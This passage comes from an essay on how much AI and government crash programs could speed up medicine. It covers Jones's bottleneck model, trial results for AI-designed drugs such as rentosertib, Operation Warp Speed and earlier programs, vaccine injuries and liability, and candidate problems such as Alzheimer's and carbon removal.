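With the strictest bottlenecks, the formula gives the same numbers as Amdahl's law, but for a different reason. If AI does half the tasks for free, the laboratory can spend twice as much on the other half, which doubles the speed of progress. The strictest bottlenecks allow no further gain. When t is −1, abundant AI work also partly makes up for a shortage of other work, which doubles the speed again, to four times the original.

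Jones's own examples start from research that already uses machines. About a third of American research spending goes on things other than labor. If all of those became infinitely productive and t were −1, progress would be 2.25 times as fast, the same as the formula gives when g is one third. But much of that third pays for buildings, materials and instruments such as microscopes, which AI can't replace. If AI could do the work of only half of that third, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

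The gains are far larger if AI also takes over people's work. People account for two thirds of spending, so if AI took over 90% of what they now do, only one fifteenth of the original spending would be on tasks that still limit progress. Progress would then be at most 15², or 225, times as fast, which is also the figure Jones gets. If AI took over a quarter of people's tasks, progress would be at most four times as fast.

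Jones defines transformative AI as AI that speeds up progress tenfold, about the speed-up that Amodei predicts for biology. With t at −1, achieving this depends more on how many research tasks AI can do than on how well it does a few of them. AI would have to take over at least about half of the tasks that people now do, however capable it was. If it took over 60% of them, it would also need to become about 100 times as productive, while at 80%, ten times would be enough.

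Amodei expects AI to direct laboratory work, so he would count much of it as something AI can do. Jones, by contrast, expects an enormous speed-up in pure mathematics and software, but perhaps only a modest one in drug development, where experiments are a large share of the tasks.

The value of t is less certain than the algebra. Jones takes −1 from an earlier study in which he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated t for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The estimates were negative in every field, with a median of about −1. But that study compared teams of people with different abilities, and nobody knows whether the same value applies to a laboratory with millions of AI researchers.

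Jones also points to tools that already far outdo people. A computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. AlphaFold made predicting protein shapes vastly easier without speeding up drug design much. These examples are good evidence that t is below zero, since otherwise one nearly infinite improvement should have caused an explosion of progress, but we can learn little from them about how far below zero it is. If a tool does 10% of the tasks, the speed-up is between 1.1 and 1.4 times for every value of t in the table, and nobody could use historical data to tell those speed-ups apart reliably. If it does 90% of the tasks, the same values of t give speed-ups of 10 to 1,000 times.

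### More medicine per dollar is not sooner medicine

Jones's model measures progress per dollar, not how long that progress takes. If progress per dollar rose fourfold, a company might start forty drug projects a year instead of ten. Patients would eventually get four times as many new drugs, but if trials and review still took seven years, they would wait at least that long for the first of the extra drugs.

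A company can fill a trial sooner by paying for more clinics, but it can't collect two years of safety data in one year, however much it spends. In the model, more spending removes ordinary bottlenecks, so the model probably makes medicine look more flexible than it is.

The model also assumes that prices stay fixed. If drug companies all used their savings to run more trials, they would compete for the same nurses, clinics and patients, and each trial would cost more. Jones considers fixed prices a reasonable starting point because research is only about 3% of the economy, but trial staff are a much smaller and more specialized group.

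Health may have a second set of bottlenecks, because a person needs the heart, brain, lungs and other organs all to work. Curing one disease often leaves the patient to die of another. Jones argues that a large increase in lifespan would require progress against many diseases at once. Amodei hopes for such progress, but the diseases with the slowest trials could limit the total gain in lifespan.

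### Time saved before trials

Insilico Medicine, a drug company that uses AI throughout its research, provides the most detailed figures on how much faster discovery has become. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports taking an average of 12 to 18 months to choose a drug candidate for animal safety studies, compared with the usual 2.5 to 4 years, and making and testing only 60 to 200 molecules per project. By July 2026 it had chosen 31 candidates, and regulators had cleared 13 of them for human trials.

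The company supplied both the figures and the comparison, and it has an interest in looking fast. If they are accurate, the saving is about two years. Drugs take an average of 14 years from idea to launch, so the total would fall to about 12, making the process about 1.17 times as fast.

The rest of the industry has not become faster. The median time from the first human trial to approval was 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials. This is weak evidence against AI because a drug approved in 2025 after ten years of trials began them in about 2015, before companies used much of today's AI.

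### How AI-designed drugs do in trials

AI-designed drugs seem to pass phase 1 more often than other drugs but do about as well in phase 2. ProMarket describes a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen AI-discovered molecules that had reached trials. Between 80% and 90% succeeded in phase 1, compared with a historical rate of about half. About 40% succeeded in phase 2, which is close to normal. IQVIA's more recent figures, given earlier, show the same pattern, with 75% succeeding in phase 1 and no advantage in phase 2. Roland cautions that IQVIA's sample of programs is fairly small and that too few have finished phase 3 to analyze.

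Two dozen molecules is also a small sample. If 20 of 24 succeeded, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 95%. Even the low end is above the historical rate, and two separate analyses found an advantage, so the advantage is probably real.

The pattern makes sense because AI models can learn a lot from older molecules about what makes a drug safe, but less about whether acting on a target will help patients. Most of these projects aimed at known targets. That may also have made phase 1 safer, because other companies had already learned what happens when a drug blocks those targets.

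A better phase 1 produces more medicines but saves less money than it might seem to. At the general success rates given earlier, raising the phase 1 success rate from 47% to 85% would increase approvals from about 7 to 12 for every 100 drugs that enter trials. But 85 drugs would enter phase 2 instead of 47, so each approval would still take about seven phase 2 trials and two phase 3 trials, which are the expensive ones.

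AI can also choose the wrong target. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. The drug did not get beyond an early trial.

### Rentosertib

Insilico's most advanced drug, rentosertib, is the best test so far of whether AI can find new biology as well as new molecules. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills patients two to four years after diagnosis. Existing drugs slow the scarring but don't reverse it.

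Insilico's software combined data from scarred tissue with published research and ranked possible targets. A protein called TNIK, which few people had studied in this disease, ranked first on one of its lists. A second program then designed molecules to block TNIK. The researchers took about 18 months to go from the target to a drug candidate, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, and then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy volunteers.

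The next trial, a small phase 2 study, enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China. Researchers randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew who received what. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* notes that the four groups were meant to be equal, which makes about 18 in each, and that patients kept taking their usual medicines.

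The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common in every group. The amount of air patients could force out of their lungs rose by an average of 98.4 milliliters at the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on placebo. Insilico reports that the benefit increased with the dose, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

Even so, the evidence that the drug works is thin. AJMC's *AI-derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial* reports that the placebo group's average change had a margin of error from −116.1 to +75.6 milliliters. If the high-dose group varied about as much, the true difference between the groups could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 250 milliliters. Results on quality of life were largely inconclusive, although coughing improved at the highest dose. The researchers called for longer and larger trials.

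Insilico announced the phase 3 trial in July 2026, which will compare one daily dose with a placebo for 52 weeks in 320 patients. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) reports that the first patient took the drug in September and that the trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results. One of the trial's lead investigators expects approval three to four years after the start if all goes well.

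Little of the time remaining in the schedule depends on invention. Fifteen months passed between the publication of the phase 2 results and the first phase 3 dose, almost as long as the AI-assisted search for the drug took. The phase 3 trial should then take 37 months, although each patient takes the drug for only 12. Most of the other 25 months will presumably go to finding 320 patients at 47 hospitals.

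### No approved AI-designed drug yet

No drug that AI discovered or designed had FDA approval by November 18, 2026, when AIAIAI.FYI last checked. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. The FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug is disputed. The company Nimbus discovered it with Schrödinger, a chemistry software maker, using physics-based simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Its target, TYK2, was already well known, and the FDA approved a rival drug against it in 2022, according to BioPharma Dive. Nimbus's head of research said "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use".

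Zasocitinib's history also bears on Amodei's argument that drugs with large effects can move through trials quickly. In its two main trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. The effect is large and easy to see within months, but approval in March 2027 would still come six or seven years after Nimbus identified the compound in 2020.

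Part of that time was surely avoidable. The drug's large effect made a shorter process possible, but psoriasis was not an emergency, so nobody was forced to move that quickly. Takeda also bought the drug from Nimbus partway through development, after a phase 2 trial. But regulators had reason to want long safety records for a long-term treatment.

Generate Biomedicines' asthma drug, an antibody that the company improved with AI, is on a similar schedule. It is in two phase 3 trials of 786 people each. The first patient received a dose in January 2026, and the company expects to finish enrolling in the first half of 2028.

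### Using AI to run trials

If finding patients and preparing paperwork take so long, AI might save more time there than in discovery. Ben Liu, the head of Formation Bio, thinks drug discovery stopped being the biggest problem long ago, because the FDA still approves only about 50 drugs a year. Formation Bio buys three or four promising drugs a year, tests them and sells the successful ones. It uses AI to recruit patients, prepare regulatory filings and match drugs to diseases. The company says this can cut the length of a trial by up to half, according to *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials—and the Business of Pharma* (Perrigo, 2026).

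None of that saving comes from the period when patients take the drug. For a trial like rentosertib's, halving the total from 37 months to about 18 would cut the time for everything except the year of treatment from 25 months to about six. Formation Bio would have to do that work almost four times as fast. This might be possible for a common disease, but it seems unlikely for a rare one.

The company has sold one drug to Sanofi for €545 million and had a minority stake in another that Eli Lilly bought for almost $2 billion. The sales show that it can pick valuable drugs, but not that its trials are twice as fast.

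A smaller improvement would still matter. Enrolling patients in three phases takes about four years at the 2025 median, and the gaps between trials add about 20 months. If AI helped companies halve both, they would save nearly three of the ten years drugs now spend between the first human trial and approval. That is more than the two years implied by Insilico's figures for discovery. This estimate is optimistic, since some patients start treatment while the trial is still enrolling others.

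Asimov Press agrees that AI can already help draft applications, choose hospitals and match patients to trials, but expects it to save little time without deep changes to regulation. Regulators have also started to use AI. Roland reports that the FDA is modernizing how it uses AI and has drafted guidance for companies that use it in their applications, while Japan's regulator has created the post of chief AI technology officer. Faster review would be welcome, but it would not shorten the trials that come before it.

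### Thinking, permission and waiting

Some jobs in a vaccine program need only good thinking, but many need more. Recruiting patients, for example, requires permission to see medical records and invite people to join a trial. Other jobs need authority over money, people or laboratories, and some consist of waiting for something to happen in the body.

| Job in 2020 | What it mostly took | What an AI doing it would need |
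|---|---|---|
| Changing two amino acids in the spike | Thinking | A computer and published research |
| Analyzing early trial results | Thinking | Access to volunteers' private data |
| Mapping the supply chain | Thinking | Information from competing companies |
| Choosing six vaccines from more than a hundred | Authority | Control of billions of dollars |
| Putting one company's orders ahead of others | Authority | Legal power over suppliers |
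| Testing the vaccine in animals | Authority, then waiting | Control of a laboratory |
| Starting phase 3 before phase 1 ended | Authority | Responsibility for volunteers' safety |
| Authorizing the vaccine | Authority | Responsibility for the public's safety |
| The gap between doses | Waiting | Nothing would help |
| Two months of safety follow-up | Waiting | Nothing would help, under the same rules |

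Jobs that need only thinking require the least trust, as long as someone checks the result. If an AI had put the two prolines in the wrong place, tests in mice would probably have revealed the mistake within weeks. Errors in a safety analysis are more dangerous, because a missed side effect could harm thousands of people before anyone noticed. A company's own statisticians could reduce that risk by repeating the analysis, but this would use up some of the time saved.

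Much of the time saved in 2020 came from companies and officials deciding more quickly to commit money. An AI could help a company decide quickly by giving it a reliable prediction. It could also make the decision itself, but only if the company let it spend the money.

The US government has begun to open some of its laboratories to AI. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, comparing its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. He told the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and the government's scientific data with AI models, and to review which of its facilities could run robotic experiments directed by AI. The department can grant this access because it owns the laboratories, but it doesn't run hospitals or approve drugs, so the mission could do much more for discovery than for trials.

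An AI that runs a laboratory can do more damage than one that only suggests experiments. It could waste scarce materials, or make something dangerous by mistake or because someone asked it to. People could approve each experiment in advance, but an AI working at 100 times human speed would soon spend most of its time waiting for approval, which is another example of Amdahl's law.

In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, used Covid-19 as an example of how trustworthy AI advisers could help governments. Officials would still make the decisions, so a government could use the advice without giving AI control of its budget. But good advice speeds things up only if officials believe it and act on it. Peter Navarro, for example, called for a vaccine program in a memo three months before the government started one.

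Moderna's dates give a rough idea of how much time faster thinking and authority together could have saved. Making the first doses for human trials took about 41 days. A small trial with two doses four weeks apart, plus two weeks to measure the immune response, would take 42 days. In the large trial, the gap between doses and two months of follow-up come to 88 days, even if every volunteer joined on the first day. These steps add up to 171 days, just under half of the actual 343.

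If every decision and form had been completed instantly, the vaccine would have taken about half as long, or 171 days. This estimate is optimistic because it allows no time to make tens of thousands of doses for the large trial. Most of the savings would have come after the first injection, between the small trial and the large one and while volunteers were enrolling. An AI could have achieved all of those savings only if it controlled money, factories and clinics. Going much below 171 days would have required a faster way to make the first doses, or regulators willing to accept a shorter follow-up.

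## Where crash programs failed, and whether they work without an emergency

The best-known crash programs are ones that worked, such as those for the atomic bomb, the moon landing, penicillin and the Covid-19 vaccines. Because fewer people remember the disappointments, the famous cases may give too hopeful an idea of what urgency and money usually achieve.

D'Souza and colleagues made a longer list for the United States. They asked an AI chatbot for important government projects with a deadline and a tangible goal, then removed poor matches and anything that cost less than $1 billion in 2023 dollars. Seven projects to develop new technology remained.

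| Program | Years | Cost in 2023 dollars | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–1946 | $37 billion | Two kinds of atomic bomb in 1945 |
| Apollo | 1961–1972 | $177 billion | Moon landing in 1969 |
| Space Shuttle | 1972–2011 | $266 billion | Flew for 30 years, at far more per flight than planned |
| GPS | 1973–1995 | $10 billion | Worked |
| Strategic Defense Initiative | 1984–1993 | $63 billion | No space-based missile defense |
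| Human Genome Project | 1990–2003 | $7 billion | Finished early |
| Operation Warp Speed | 2020–2021 | $21 billion | Four authorized vaccines |

Five of the seven clearly did what they set out to do, but the seven are a poor sample. A chatbot trained on published writing will tend to name projects people still write about. The billion-dollar cutoff also excludes smaller efforts, such as the medical research program of the Second World War, which cost about $400 million in today's money. That program's contract records survive almost complete, so they give a better idea of how the less famous parts of a crash program turn out.

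### Malaria

Malaria research received $5.5 million of the program's $24.7 million in contract money, more than any other division, according to Gross and Sampat. Doctors already treated malaria with quinine, which comes from the bark of a tropical tree, but nearly all the American supply came from Java, which Japan captured in 1942. General Douglas MacArthur feared that for every army division at the front, he would have a second sick with malaria and a third recovering from it.

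The search for a substitute relied on parallel development. Laboratories tested more than 14,000 compounds in animals, and doctors tried 80 of them in people. A central office collected results from over 100 companies and institutions. Companies could submit compounds in confidence, which persuaded more of them to take part but also caused bitter arguments about how much to tell the other participants.

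The best drug to emerge was chloroquine, which arrived too late to help during the war but became a revolutionary treatment afterward. Chemists at the German company Bayer had already made it in 1934 and set it aside as too toxic. Reading about the earlier work might not have saved the Americans much time, since the Germans had recorded the drug as a failure.

The troops relied on atabrine, another German drug, which Americans could buy before the war. Soldiers hated it because it discolored their skin, upset their stomachs and, they believed, made them impotent. American companies made it by a slightly different process from the original, so nobody knew whether the process or the drug caused these problems. By 1943 researchers had established that it was safe and effective, and MacArthur more or less ordered his men to take it. Malaria cases had fallen sharply by 1944, as Gross and Sampat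 recount.

The program's main wartime benefit came from careful study of an existing drug, as happened later with dexamethasone for Covid-19. Screening thousands of compounds at once found a better drug, but only after the deadline.

### The wartime medical program as a whole

Other parts of the program also had uneven results. A wartime commission developed the first licensed American flu vaccine in less than two years, using methods for isolating and growing the virus that scientists had worked out in the 1930s. Scientists understood anthrax and other exotic germs less well, and efforts against them failed. Wartime research across all government agencies contributed to new or improved vaccines for 10 of the 28 diseases that vaccines could prevent by the end of the century.

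American forces lost far fewer people to disease in the Second World War than in earlier wars. The ratio of deaths from disease to deaths from injuries fell from about 1 to 1 in the First World War to 0.07 to 1 in the Second. This comparison overstates the improvement because the 1918 influenza pandemic killed tens of thousands of soldiers. Some of the improvement also came from older sulfa drugs and better sanitation rather than the research program.

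The larger effects came after the war. Gross and Sampat (2025), in *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War*, collected all 590 of the program's contracts and 5.5 million scientific papers published between 1930 and 1970. They used software to sort both by subject, following the National Library of Medicine's index for medical research. Then they compared growth before and after the war in subjects with at least one wartime contract and subjects with none. They made similar comparisons for new drugs, drug companies and medical textbooks.

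| Outcome | Difference for the subjects or companies the program supported |
|---|---|
| Papers in subjects little studied before the war | 50% to 100% more a year, lasting until at least 1970 |
| Papers in subjects already well studied | More during the war, but back to the 1940 level by 1970 |
| New drugs of a given type in the 1950s | One or two more a year |
| New drugs from a given company | About one more a year at the peak |
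| Pages in a leading medical textbook | 20% to 30% more by the early 1950s |

Officials did not choose subjects at random, so research on some of them might have grown anyway. This is a real problem for the well-studied subjects, where research was already increasing before the war, but less so for the neglected subjects, which had shown little growth. Gross and Sampat also looked at medical problems that mattered to the army in the First World War, when the government had no such research program, and found little lasting effect, which suggests that war alone doesn't explain the growth. The company results are harder to interpret because officials deliberately picked firms with useful skills, and those firms might have done well in the 1950s without a contract.

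These findings suggest that crash programs can produce new knowledge as well as use what already exists. People working on urgent practical problems ran into basic questions and built tools that others went on using. Every company in the wartime steroid project later sold a steroid drug, and the malaria program's screening methods became a model for testing cancer drugs. Papers in basic science increased more than papers in clinical medicine. But many of the benefits took a decade or more to appear, so while they are a good argument for funding such programs, they give little reason to expect quick cures.

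### The War on Cancer

In January 1971 President Richard Nixon called for an effort to conquer cancer as concentrated as those that had split the atom and taken men to the moon. He signed the National Cancer Act that December. Some campaigners had hoped for a cure by 1976, the country's 200th birthday. The biologist Sol Spiegelman objected that an all-out effort would be like trying to reach the moon without knowing Newton's laws of gravity.

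The National Cancer Institute's budget more than tripled between 1971 and 1976, but the cancer death rate kept rising. Adjusted for the aging of the population, it rose from about 199 deaths per 100,000 Americans in 1975 to 215 in 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, largely because fewer people smoke. Earlier detection and better treatments also helped, and some of those treatments came from research the campaign paid for.

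One part of the effort looked for viruses that cause cancer in people, in the hope of making vaccines against them. It found no viruses that cause the common cancers, but its methods for studying retroviruses helped scientists identify HIV in the early 1980s. This resembles the pattern after the Second World War.

Cancer research in 1971 had money, public support and a famous precedent, but it lacked a single target. Cancer is many diseases, and nobody knew which genes drove them. The more recent Cancer Moonshot is much smaller, with a budget of $1.8 billion over seven years, about as much as Operation Warp Speed spent in a month. D'Souza and colleagues think a limited program may be sensible, since companies already have an enormous incentive to find a cure.

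### Covid-19 drugs and tests

Operation Warp Speed also tried to develop drugs, and a sister program at the NIH developed tests. Both responded to the same emergency as the vaccine effort and used many of the same methods, but they were less successful.

By November 2020 the FDA had granted four emergency authorizations for treatments: the antiviral remdesivir, blood plasma from recovered patients, the antibody bamlanivimab, and the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine. It had already withdrawn the hydroxychloroquine authorization after less than three months. Later trials found little or no benefit from plasma in most hospital patients, and new variants of the virus soon made bamlanivimab useless on its own.

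Antibodies are the most informative case because the government used the same methods for them as for vaccines. It backed several candidates, paid for manufacturing before the trials ended and placed advance orders, including $450 million for 70,000 to 300,000 doses from Regeneron. Good organization got the antibodies to patients quickly, and they worked at first, but it could not prevent them from losing effectiveness as the virus changed.

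Pfizer's antiviral pill Paxlovid was much more useful, but the FDA did not authorize it until December 2021, a year after the first vaccines. Pfizer's chemists started from a compound the company had designed after the 2003 SARS outbreak, but they still had to design and test a new molecule, while Moderna could put a new sequence into a vaccine design it already had.

Testing went wrong from the start. The first kits from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were contaminated and gave false results. By March 17, 2020, the United States had tested 125 people per million, compared with more than 5,000 per million in South Korea, although both countries had found their first case at about the same time.

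The NIH program started with $1.5 billion and chose companies through a quick contest in which experts questioned the applicants. It aimed to enable 6 million tests a day by December 2020. Its achievement was substantial but late. By October 2021 it had contributed to 32 authorized products and more than 840 million tests, about 140 days' supply at the planned rate.

In an early draft of their paper, D'Souza and colleagues blamed regulation for much of the delay in home testing. The FDA had approved only one home test for a specific infection before the pandemic, and it judged new ones mainly by how accurately they diagnosed individuals, giving little weight to the infections that frequent testing might prevent. One company, Lucira, filed for bankruptcy the same week the FDA authorized its combined home test for Covid-19 and flu.

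The published version is more cautious about the overall record and calls for further research. It notes that the drug and test programs had less money and looser management than the vaccine program. That probably explains some of the difference in results, especially for tests, where the science was comparatively simple. It explains less for drugs, because scientists had no general method of making an antiviral pill for a new virus.

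### When speed endangers people

A factory built too early can waste money, but its funders usually know the risk. Speed can also injure patients and volunteers, who may know much less about the risk and gain nothing personally from the time saved.

The wartime program tested drugs and vaccines on prisoners and on patients in institutions, which Gross and Sampat note would not be allowed today. At Stateville prison in Illinois, researchers infected more than 400 inmates with malaria to test new drugs. The men signed consent forms, but they were paid and could hope for earlier release, so it is doubtful how freely they consented. In Michigan, researchers gave an experimental flu vaccine to patients in psychiatric hospitals and later exposed some of them to the virus. Some of these patients were probably unable to consent. The tests gave answers quickly partly because the subjects were confined.

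The polio vaccine caused a different kind of accident. On April 12, 1955, researchers announced that a trial of 1.8 million children had succeeded, and the government licensed the vaccine within hours. Cutter Laboratories, one of the manufacturers, had failed to kill all the virus in some batches, and about 120,000 children received doses containing live virus. Some 40,000 people developed mild polio, about 200 were paralyzed to some degree, and ten died. The victims included family members and neighbors who caught the virus from vaccinated children.

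The trial had been careful, and several laboratories had checked the batches given to the children in it. The danger came from expanding production quickly while relying mainly on each manufacturer's own tests. Something similar nearly happened in 2021, when workers at a Baltimore plant contaminated Janssen's Covid-19 vaccine with material from AstraZeneca's. The mistake ruined up to 15 million doses, but quality checks caught it before any reached the public.

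In 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one of them. President Gerald Ford, fearing a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, announced a plan to vaccinate every American. More than 40 million people got the vaccine in ten weeks. Officials stopped the campaign that December because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or more than 400 in all. The epidemic never came, so the vaccine had no benefit to offset this harm.

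| Vaccine | Main harm | Who was legally responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Cutter polio vaccine, 1955 | About 200 people with paralysis, 10 deaths | The company |
| Swine flu, 1976 | About one extra case of nerve disease per 100,000 people | The federal government |
| Janssen Covid-19 | 60 cases of a clotting disorder by March 2022, including 9 deaths, after about 18 million doses | In most cases nobody, though a federal fund could pay |
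| mRNA Covid-19 | Heart inflammation, in about one in 10,000 boys of 16 and 17 after a second Pfizer dose | In most cases nobody, though a federal fund could pay |

Most of the heart inflammation cases were mild, and the benefits of the Covid-19 vaccines far outweighed the harm for the population as a whole, though the margin was smaller for healthy teenage boys than for older people.

The last column of the table shows how the law changed. A jury found that Cutter had not been negligent but had to pay anyway, because it had sold a vaccine that was unsafe. After that, manufacturers could lose a lawsuit even if they had followed the rules. In 1976 their insurers refused to cover the swine flu vaccine, and manufacturers would not release it until Congress agreed that injured people should sue the government instead. The government paid out tens of millions of dollars.

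A 2005 law protected Covid-19 vaccine manufacturers and vaccinators from nearly all lawsuits, with an exception for willful misconduct. Injured people could apply to a federal fund, but normally only within a year, and the fund doesn't pay for pain and suffering. By mid-2025 it had received more than 13,000 Covid-19 claims and compensated a few dozen. The fund for ordinary childhood vaccines allows three years and pays for pain and suffering.

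Legal protection probably helped companies move quickly, but it also shifted part of the burden of speed onto the few people whom the vaccines injured. The government could easily have afforded to compensate them better. Paying $1 million each to 10,000 people would have cost $10 billion, which is less than the pandemic was costing the United States every ten hours.

### Scale, speed and spillovers

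In the early draft, D'Souza and colleagues proposed three conditions for deciding where to try another crash program: scale, speed and spillovers. The problem must be too large for one agency's usual budget. Delay must do serious damage. And much of the benefit must go to people other than the buyer, so private companies would not earn enough to do the work themselves. A vaccinated person, for example, also protects strangers but doesn't get paid for it.

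| Problem | Scale | Solution needed within | Who benefits besides the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | National | A month | People who would have caught the infection |
| Global warming | National | A year | Everyone affected by the climate |
| Natural disaster | Regional | A week | The wider economy |
| Cancer | National | A decade | Others who share the cost of care |
| Alzheimer's | National | A decade | Others who share the cost of care |

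They conclude that wars, pandemics and global warming meet all three conditions, while cancer and Alzheimer's do not.

This short test leaves out whether anyone knows how to solve the problem. HIV in 1984 would have passed because it was a national problem, urgent and infectious, but a crash vaccine program would very likely have failed. The published paper replaces the three conditions with five: national importance, urgency, a need for unusual coordination, a well-defined technological goal, and a market that won't do the job by itself. The fourth addresses the omission, because D'Souza and colleagues say nobody can define the product well while much of the basic science is missing. They put mRNA vaccines at about level 6 or 7 of the nine readiness levels just before the pandemic.

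Others who admire Operation Warp Speed suggest similar limits on copying it. The Federation of American Scientists' *The COVID Emergency is Almost Over* (2023) recommends a readiness level of at least 5. Marginal Revolution's *What Operation Warp Speed Did, Didn’t and Can’t Do* (2022) warns against expecting federal money to solve other problems at the same speed. The Institute for Progress thinks that for most problems the full model would cost more than it was worth. They all want governments to copy parts of the program, which makes their doubts about copying all of it somewhat more credible.

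#### Alzheimer's disease

Alzheimer's is a large enough problem for a crash program, since it may be the first or second leading cause of lost years of life in rich countries by 2040. But D'Souza and colleagues argue that it fails most of the other conditions. It isn't infectious, so treating one person doesn't protect anyone else. New cases arrive steadily, so there is no need to build factories in a rush. An effective drug would be very profitable without government help. The basic science also needs more work, and Congress already funds it through the usual process, with $3.8 billion in 2023. According to Statecraft's *How to Replicate Operation Warp Speed*, Alex Azar, the health secretary during Operation Warp Speed, has also explained why the model would not work for Alzheimer's.

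The argument about profits is the weakest of these. D'Souza and colleagues themselves note that a company may earn about the same from a product whether it starts selling this year or in five years. A large market can therefore lead companies to develop a drug eventually, but not necessarily soon, and a delay of several years would matter a great deal to people who are now 70. The state of the science is a better reason for doubt.

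They do favor borrowing some features of crash programs. For example, the government could pay for approaches that most companies neglect and help researchers recruit patients faster. Dartmouth's *Accelerating Innovation Based on Pandemic Lessons* (2024) adds pull funding, or payment for success. These measures don't require a general in charge, direct access to the White House or a deadline.

#### Carbon removal

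Removing carbon dioxide from the air is a much better candidate for a crash program. Almost all of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it, so there is hardly any market without a tax or subsidy. The goal is also easy to state. D'Souza and colleagues suggest removing 1 billion tons a year by 2030, 3 billion by 2040 and 6 billion by 2050, for less than $100 a ton.

Removing 6 billion tons of carbon dioxide a year at $100 a ton would cost $600 billion annually. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2022 that each ton causes $190 in damage, so the benefit would be about $1.1 trillion a year. But if the price stayed above $190, each ton would cost more to remove than the damage it prevented. The case for a crash program therefore depends on whether engineers can lower the price, and a deadline cannot guarantee that.

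The urgency is also less clear than the table suggests, because carbon dioxide does damage over many decades and a goal for 2050 leaves time to try some methods in sequence and learn from the failures. Writing about climate technology generally, Gross and Sampat point out that the army was the only customer for the atomic bomb, whereas new energy technology has to suit millions of users around the world, many of whom already own equipment that works. Carbon removal avoids part of this difficulty because governments could buy it directly, but they would have to keep buying it for decades, a very different commitment from a single order for vaccine.

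### Keeping the method alive after 2021

Crash programs tend to break up once the danger passes, because people will work nights and give up control of their own agencies for a few months but not indefinitely. A deputy director of the wartime research agency wrote that nothing could hold the group together after the pressure of war ended. Slaoui left Operation Warp Speed early in 2021, and normal procedures soon returned.

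Interest in preparing for the next emergency fades in the same way. Congress created a fund in 1983 to give health officials ready money when a crisis began, but put nothing into it for the two decades before Covid-19. The government let about 20 million doses of a vaccine that works against mpox expire in the national stockpile before the 2022 outbreak.

#### A vaccine in 100 days

The most ambitious attempt to improve on the speed of 2020 is the goal of having a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat, which the foundation CEPI proposed and the G7 governments endorsed in 2021. Meeting it would take more than speeding up the steps used in 2020. In Pfizer's trial, each volunteer needed about 81 days for two doses and the safety follow-up, which would leave 19 days for everything else. Pfizer also initially took 110 days to produce a batch of vaccine, later cut to 60, according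 to Asterisk.

CEPI plans to do as much of the work as possible in advance. Scientists would prepare and test vaccines for each important family of viruses, then adapt the nearest one when a new virus appeared. Regulators would allow the adapted vaccine's first use on less evidence, perhaps relying on immune responses, and the large trials would continue afterwards.

Recent outbreaks in Africa show that part of the 100-day plan can work. In 2024 Rwanda began giving health workers an experimental vaccine nine days after it declared an outbreak of Marburg virus. In early 2025 Uganda started a trial of an Ebola vaccine four days after confirming an outbreak. Both vaccines had already been through early human trials, and doses were available. But health workers contained both outbreaks before researchers could find out how well the vaccines protected people. No new pandemic has yet tested the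 full plan.

#### Project NextGen and the mRNA cancellations

The US government launched Project NextGen in April 2023 with $5 billion to develop new Covid-19 treatments and vaccines that lasted longer and blocked infection better. It paid for several candidates at once, as Operation Warp Speed had, but unlike Warp Speed it made no large advance orders and mostly used ordinary research awards. As of D'Souza and colleagues' 2024 draft, it had committed about $2 billion.

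NextGen moved much more slowly than Warp Speed. Warp Speed's first phase 3 trials began about two months after its launch, but NextGen took around a year and a half to begin its first 10,000-person trials, which were only phase 2. Some of that delay was reasonable, because the new vaccines used less familiar methods such as pills and nasal sprays, and most people already had some immunity. Still, NextGen had plenty of money, which suggests that money alone is not enough to reproduce the speed of 2020.

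Political support then disappeared. In May 2025 the health department announced a $500 million project based on killed whole viruses, a much older approach, and turned away from NextGen's emphasis on Covid-19. It also canceled Moderna's bird flu vaccine contract that month. In August it began winding down 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said mRNA vaccines protect poorly against nose and throat infections. Many scientists replied that the vaccines had prevented a great many deaths, even though people could still catch the virus.

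mRNA research continued after the cancellations. Companies kept developing mRNA cancer treatments, and in December 2025 CEPI agreed to pay up to $54 million toward a large trial of Moderna's bird flu vaccine. But the cancellations removed much of the government money for preparing mRNA technology for future pandemics. A country that wants to repeat the speed of 2020 has to pay for years of work that may seem pointless at the time, and a single change of administration can stop that work.

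#### A treatment for one infant

A striking recent success came without a national program. KJ Muldoon was born in Pennsylvania in August 2024 with a rare genetic disease that lets ammonia build up in the blood. About half of babies with the severe form die in infancy. Doctors and scientists in Philadelphia designed a gene editor to correct the exact error in his DNA, tested it in cells, mice and monkeys, and gave him the first dose in February 2025, about six months after they began. The FDA cleared the treatment within a week of receiving the application.

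After three doses, KJ could eat more protein and needed less medicine, and he went home in June. He still needs long-term monitoring, and results from one patient can't show how well the treatment would work in others.

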